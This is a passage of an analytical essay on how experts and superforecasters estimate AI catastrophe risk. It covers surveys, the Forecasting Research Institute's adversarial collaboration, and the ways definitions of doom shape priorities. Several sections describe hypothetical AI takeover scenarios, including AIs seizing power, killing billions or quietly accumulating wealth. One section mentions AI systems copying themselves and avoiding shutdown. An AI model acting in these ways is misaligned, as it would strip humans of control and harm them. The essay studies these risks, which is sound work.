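The question about size used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. That leaves 30% for level 7 or lower. Superforecasters gave similar probabilities of 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

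Among panelists who answered this question twice, nine months apart, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. This doesn't mean they became more optimistic or more pessimistic, because an AI that cured every disease and an AI that killed everyone would both rank very high on the scale.

57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of a positive effect.

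People who expect AI to be good overall can also expect serious losses. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. A slightly smaller share of the public (66.7%) expected people to become worse at forming such relationships, but only 48.6% expected them to become better at solving problems.

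Separate answers about size and direction still don't show how likely a large and good impact is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance to an impact at level 9 or 10, the same as the experts' average, and a 60% chance to a positive impact. The probability of an impact that is both large and positive could then be anything from 0% to 35%. The forecaster might think that AI will be good as long as its impact isn't too large, or that any very large impact will be good. Readers can tell these views apart only if the forecaster gives probabilities for combinations of size and direction.

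In 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak proposed five "worlds" that combine size and direction in this way:

| World | What AI becomes | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress runs out of steam | Less change than people expected |
| Futurama | A tool as important as those of the industrial revolution | Mostly good |
| AI-Dystopia | The same kind of tool | Mostly bad, with mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny elite |
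| Singularia | Self-improving systems far beyond humans | The AIs treat people kindly and provide abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | The same kind of systems | The AIs cause human extinction, through hostility or indifference |

Of two people who both give Paperclipalypse a 10% probability, one might put most of the remaining 90% on Futurama and Singularia, and the other might put most of it on AI-Dystopia. Their entries on a list of p(doom) figures would be the same. Aaronson's own entry on the public list is 5–50%, with the footnoted caveat that the answer depends on the definition of doom.

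Christiano's figures don't fit neatly into the five worlds. His 54% could include AI-Fizzle, Futurama, Singularia and temporary kinds of AI-Dystopia, while permanent kinds belong in his 15%. He gave 11% to a takeover that leaves most people alive, which doesn't clearly match any of the worlds. The AIs would be too powerful for Futurama, perhaps not kind enough for Singularia, and not deadly enough for Paperclipalypse. Anyone assigning probabilities would need a sixth world for this outcome.

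Sorting bad futures by cause is less suitable for this purpose. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups them into families that include catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. These families are useful for thinking about prevention, but they overlap. For example, a small group might misuse AI to seize power and then lose control of the AI.

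### The costs of separate figures

Five percentages look more scientific than one, even when all of them are guesses. Christiano warned readers to treat his estimates as having "0.5 significant figures". He might give 50% for something one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He said that only his 15% estimate for a takeover by AIs that humans build had much to do with his work, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that.

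One way to take the joke literally is to round each figure to whichever of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% is closest by ratio. Christiano's 20%, 22% and 46% then all become 30%, so a takeover and irreversible damage of any kind get the same probability. Figures that add up to exactly 100% are nearly always more precise than the beliefs behind them. After rounding, the five rows of his table become 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, which add up to only 70%.

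The last row is the least reliable because it absorbs the errors in all the others. If each of Christiano's four bad outcomes were 1.5 times as likely, they would total 69% and leave 31% for the last row. If each were only two-thirds as likely, they would leave 69%. An estimate built from a long chain of guesses is also sensitive to errors. The blogger's 2.6% depends partly on two 70% chances that alignment succeeds, and lowering both to 50% raises the result to 7.2%.

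Forecasters can avoid some false precision by choosing their words carefully. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term as "a meaningful risk", which one reader could take as 2% and another as 30%. Christiano's later phrase, more like 10% than 1%, is much clearer and doesn't imply that he could tell 10% from 12%.

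The total can also mislead if the categories don't cover everything. One commenter responded to Christiano with four figures: takeover 24%, doom 31%, fine 36%, and 33% for something that fits none of the categories. The 24% is part of the 31%, so the other three add up to 100%. The commenter had set aside a third of the probability for surprises, given misuse of AI a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and split the rest 60 to 40 between solving alignment first and AI taking over first. For takeover, this gives

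0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 0.24.

Including a row for surprises is honest, but it leaves a wide range for p(doom). If every surprise turned out badly, this person's p(doom) would be 64% instead of 31%.

Requiring probabilities to add up to 100% may change people's answers, as it may have done when AI researchers divided 100% among five levels of impact. Without that requirement, people can give inconsistent probabilities. It seems best to ask for the probability of each important outcome separately first, then show people the total and let them revise.

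The same commenter noticed that many of these numbers resembled Christiano's, but took the resemblance mainly as a sign that such numbers are not very informative, since someone who has no idea what will happen may well give each outcome between 15% and 40%. Christiano largely agreed. He thought his figures added little to three statements: an AI takeover could really happen, a great deal will change within ten years of powerful AI, and the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures.

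Those statements are easier to remember than the table and harder to misquote. But they leave out that Christiano thought irreversible damage was about as likely as not, and that more than half of that risk involved no takeover. The figures are useful for broad comparisons like these, but not for judging whether his 22% for takeover is really higher than his 20% for mass death.

Publishing more figures also gives other people more to choose from. In 2023, journalists could still pick the most or least alarming number, even though Christiano's post was already online. A single p(doom) is no safer, because people can attach any outcome or date they like to it, as they did with Amodei's 25%. A speaker can make misquotation harder by leading with one figure and stating its outcome and date in the same short sentence, so that anyone who copies the sentence also copies the definition.

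### A filled-in example

An imaginary forecaster might report the following probabilities in December 2026. They cover the period to the end of 2050, and account for the chance that nobody builds powerful AI by then and for whatever the forecaster expects people to do about the risks. Each row excludes everything in the rows above it.

| Outcome by the end of 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4% |
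| AI takes over, and some humans survive | 8% |
| An AI-related disaster kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 3% |
| A few people use AI to gain power that nobody can realistically take from them | 5% |
| Life is worse for most people than in 2026 | 15% |
| Life is about as good for most people as in 2026 | 25% |
| Life is better for most people than in 2026 | 40% |

The forecaster attributes three of the 4 percentage points for extinction to a takeover, so the total for takeover is 11%. About 1 point, spread over the second and fourth rows, is for futures with so much suffering that extinction would be better. The forecaster says any of the first four figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

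The sentence for journalists reads: "There is about a 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 and about an 11% chance that AI takes over by then, with the 11% including most of the 4%."

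## What separate estimates reveal about disagreement and priorities

To find out how much of the disagreement about p(doom) comes from defining the term differently, someone has to ask both sides the same question, with a fixed outcome and date, and see whether their answers still differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 in an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups of eleven who took part. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.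 Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

### The gap that remained under one definition

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million consecutive years, starting before 2100.

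The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, still below the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%. This shows that a very large disagreement can persist even when people use the same definition. The size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

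At least one forecast may have changed partly because the forecaster classified outcomes differently, and not necessarily because they became more optimistic. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and one of them did so by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.

The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to kill billions of people, not only about whether a few would survive. The organisers checked this by also asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group.

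If nearly every existential catastrophe would involve mass death on this scale, these answers imply how likely each group thought such a disaster was to become an existential catastrophe. The implied chance was about 63% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 32) and 12% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 1). Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether the disaster would happen, on which they differed by a factor of 32. They differed by a factor of about 5 on whether humanity would recover from it.

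### Wider outcomes and a longer period

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a broader set of harms over a longer period. They asked whether AI would cause extinction, a fall of at least half in the human population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points | 167 |
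| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points | 32 |
| Any of the broader harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Widening the outcome greatly reduced the ratio between the forecasts, but the difference in percentage points actually grew. Only the longer period reduced both.

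Some of the agreement over a thousand years could come from the way probabilities accumulate. Suppose one person expects a constant risk of 1% per decade and another expects 5%. By 2100, their cumulative probabilities are about 7% and 33%, close to the two groups' answers for the broader harms. After a thousand years, they are 63% and 99%. The second person still thinks every decade is five times as dangerous, but the ratio between their totals has fallen from more than 4 to less than 2.

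The two groups didn't expect constant risks, however. The concerned group gave the broader harms a 3% chance of first happening between 2100 and 2200 and a 1% chance in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20%. For anything after 2100, the sceptics were therefore the more worried group. (Their medians for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30%, because medians of separate questions need not add up.)

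The groups also expected different harms. The median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among the concerned group. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance of a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The thousand-year totals of 30% and 40% are close, and they don't show that the groups disagreed about both what would happen and when.

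### Greenblatt's objection to the definition

Ryan Greenblatt objected that the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He expects AIs in power to expand the economy enormously and keep some humans alive, so in most of the takeovers he envisions, the economy would stay far above $1 trillion and the population above one million.

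In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AIs kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of the resources, which would still support a very large population. In another, AIs obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with nearly all wealth and power without killing anyone. In a third, they kill almost everyone but preserve enough frozen people to restore humanity later. Greenblatt counts all three as existential catastrophes because humanity loses most of its long-term potential, though he accepts that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful ones are.

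If someone shared Greenblatt's proportion and answered 5% to the institute's question, their full estimate of existential catastrophe from takeover would be about 20%. But most of the concerned group can't have shared it. The median answer of 20% would imply a full estimate of 80%, and the highest answer, 55%, would imply 220%. Most of the group evidently expected an AI catastrophe to be much deadlier than Greenblatt did. People who worry about AI can therefore disagree substantially about what worries them.

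The institute replied that it had found no fair way to test for the dystopias and lost potential in Ord's definition. It also said that its advisers from the concerned side had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

Greenblatt suggested testing for loss of control by asking whether the AIs in charge could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. He would also require that either nobody had intended these AIs to take over from humanity, or the people who chose them would regret it once they saw the results. The institute found this helpful. A panel of experts might be able to judge the first condition, but the second would require them to guess how people would later feel about their choice. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the test had to be so complicated.

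The study's closest measure of loss of control was a question about when AI would replace people as the main influence on the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't consider such a replacement bad, so the answers aren't forecasts of when a catastrophe would happen. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

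### Why debate changed so few forecasts

In the earlier XPT, specialists and superforecasters discussed identical questions for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts, according to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023).

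Misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap between the two groups. Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the superforecasters had not had enough time to understand the arguments about AI. The adversarial collaboration gave them more time, along with reading material and one-to-one calls with people who disagreed, and afterwards each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

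The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' figures, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

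If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

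Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics thought that robots would improve more slowly, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to deploy such AI widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Faster progress would give such a sceptic a reason to expect some of that later risk sooner.

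Progress has been faster than the superforecasters expected. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
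| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' timelines, though not a very strong one, because all four results reflect the same general trend and so count for less than four independent tests. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

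Even perfect forecasts of benchmark results would not settle the main disagreement, because benchmarks measure how fast AI improves. Much of the gap between estimates for 2100 comes from disagreement about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

### Two people at 20%

Some estimates with the same headline figure differ in ways that have large practical consequences. Suppose Maya and Tom both give a p(doom) of 20% for this century. Maya means a 20% chance of extinction, while Tom means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance that humanity permanently loses control but everyone lives comfortably.

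With eight billion people alive, Maya's expected number of deaths is

0.20 × 8 billion = 1.6 billion,

and Tom's is

0.02 × 8 billion = 160 million.

Maya and Tom may still expect to lose the same share of humanity's long-term potential. If AIs would control nearly all resources in all these futures and do nothing valuable with them, both expect to lose about 20%. But if AIs that spare people would also create a future half as good as the one humanity could have had, Tom's expected loss falls to 11% (2% + 0.18 × 50%).

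Suppose Maya and Tom can pay for one of two projects. The first would halve the chance of each of these AI disasters, and the second would save 300 million expected lives by preventing pandemics. If they care only about deaths, Maya should choose the AI project, which would save 800 million expected lives by her estimates, while Tom should choose the pandemic project, because the AI project would save only 80 million by his. If they care only about long-term potential, and the pandemics would not have threatened it, both should choose the AI project.

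To predict people's choices, we need to know their values as well as their probabilities. In the discussion under *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, one reader suggested that AI companies and the public care less about the distant future than the people who first studied existential risk. Someone who discounts future welfare by 1% a year gives a loss a thousand years from now about 0.004% of the weight of the same loss today. Another reader thought AI systems would probably make better use of the universe than people would, and so worried about doom but not about losing control of distant galaxies. That reader might not count the outcome in Tom's 18% estimate as a loss.

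### When the distinctions change priorities

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that people should probably act much the same whether they expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of people on average or 90%, and whether they put its chance of causing extinction at 10% or 90%. Even without extinction, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse.

Paul Christiano similarly wrote, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and that the exact figure had little effect on how much he cared about AI risk. He also cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, apart from whether people die.

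Their position is convincing for people who already give great weight to humanity's long-term potential. It is weaker for someone who counts only deaths. Take Christiano's 2023 figures of 22% for an AI takeover and 9% for other disasters that kill most people soon after powerful AI arrives, and suppose the other disasters kill three-quarters of humanity on average. The expected share of humanity killed is then:

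- takeover, if it kills 25% of people on average: 0.22 × 25% = 5.5%
- takeover, if it kills 90% of people on average: 0.22 × 90% = 19.8%
- other disasters: 0.09 × 75% ≈ 6.8%

Wars and other disasters are the larger danger under the lower figure for takeover, but under the higher figure takeover is about three times as dangerous as they are. The range that Greenblatt considers unimportant for most people's decisions could therefore reverse this person's priorities.

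Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that AI will almost certainly kill everyone could win their support, but it would mislead them if the speaker's real concern was lost potential and survival was fairly likely. The participant compared this to climate activists who falsely claim that missing an emissions target would soon kill everybody. Nate Soares, who had written the post, denied that he was misleading anyone. He thought extinction was likely, and suspected that on reflection people would care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Still, members of the public need the distinction between extinction and lost potential to apply their own priorities, even if it doesn't affect an expert's.

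A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both are far too high. Expected deaths are 48 million at 1% and 1.2 billion at 25%, so either probability would justify a precaution that required little sacrifice. But agreeing that both risks are unacceptable doesn't settle how much to give up to reduce them. If a measure removed the whole risk but caused 100 million deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, it would save lives on balance at 25% but not at 1%.

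Separating outcomes is most useful when they need different remedies. Better alignment could prevent AIs from taking over against everyone's wishes, but it wouldn't stop a small group from seizing power with AIs that obey them, and might even help them. Before the February 2026 summit on existential security, 43 of the 59 attendees who shared their answers wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78 for this risk and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one, so the negative average doesn't necessarily mean they wanted cuts. Still, a single p(doom) could not have shown that they wanted to treat the two kinds of takeover differently.

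The same reasoning applies to the choice between preventing catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity survives. The earlier example, with an 80% chance of survival and an average value of 10%, comes from Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, which also gives more extreme cases. If survival is 95% likely and surviving futures achieve 5% of their possible value, perfecting those futures would gain 361 times as much as guaranteeing survival. At 99% and 1%, it would gain 9,801 times as much. Forethought argues that better estimates of the two numbers would be very useful for setting priorities. However, the ratios don't show which problem is easier to work on.

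Even when the risk is high, improving the futures in which humanity survives could add more expected value than making survival more likely. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* argues against judging every project by how much it raises the chance of survival. If the chance of survival is only 10%, guaranteeing it would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. But if surviving futures achieve only 1% of their possible value on average, perfecting them would multiply the expected value by a hundred.

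From 17 to 23 March 2025, the effective altruism community's online forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Participants debated whether it is better for additional work to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to raise the value of futures in which "we" survive. In the *Discussion thread Existential Choices Debate Week*, one participant doubted that the question would guide many decisions, because much existing work affects both.

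The same participant took "extinction" to mean the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs. By that definition, "we" would survive an AI takeover that killed every human, so research to prevent such a takeover would count as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. If "extinction" means the death of all humans, the same research counts as preventing extinction.
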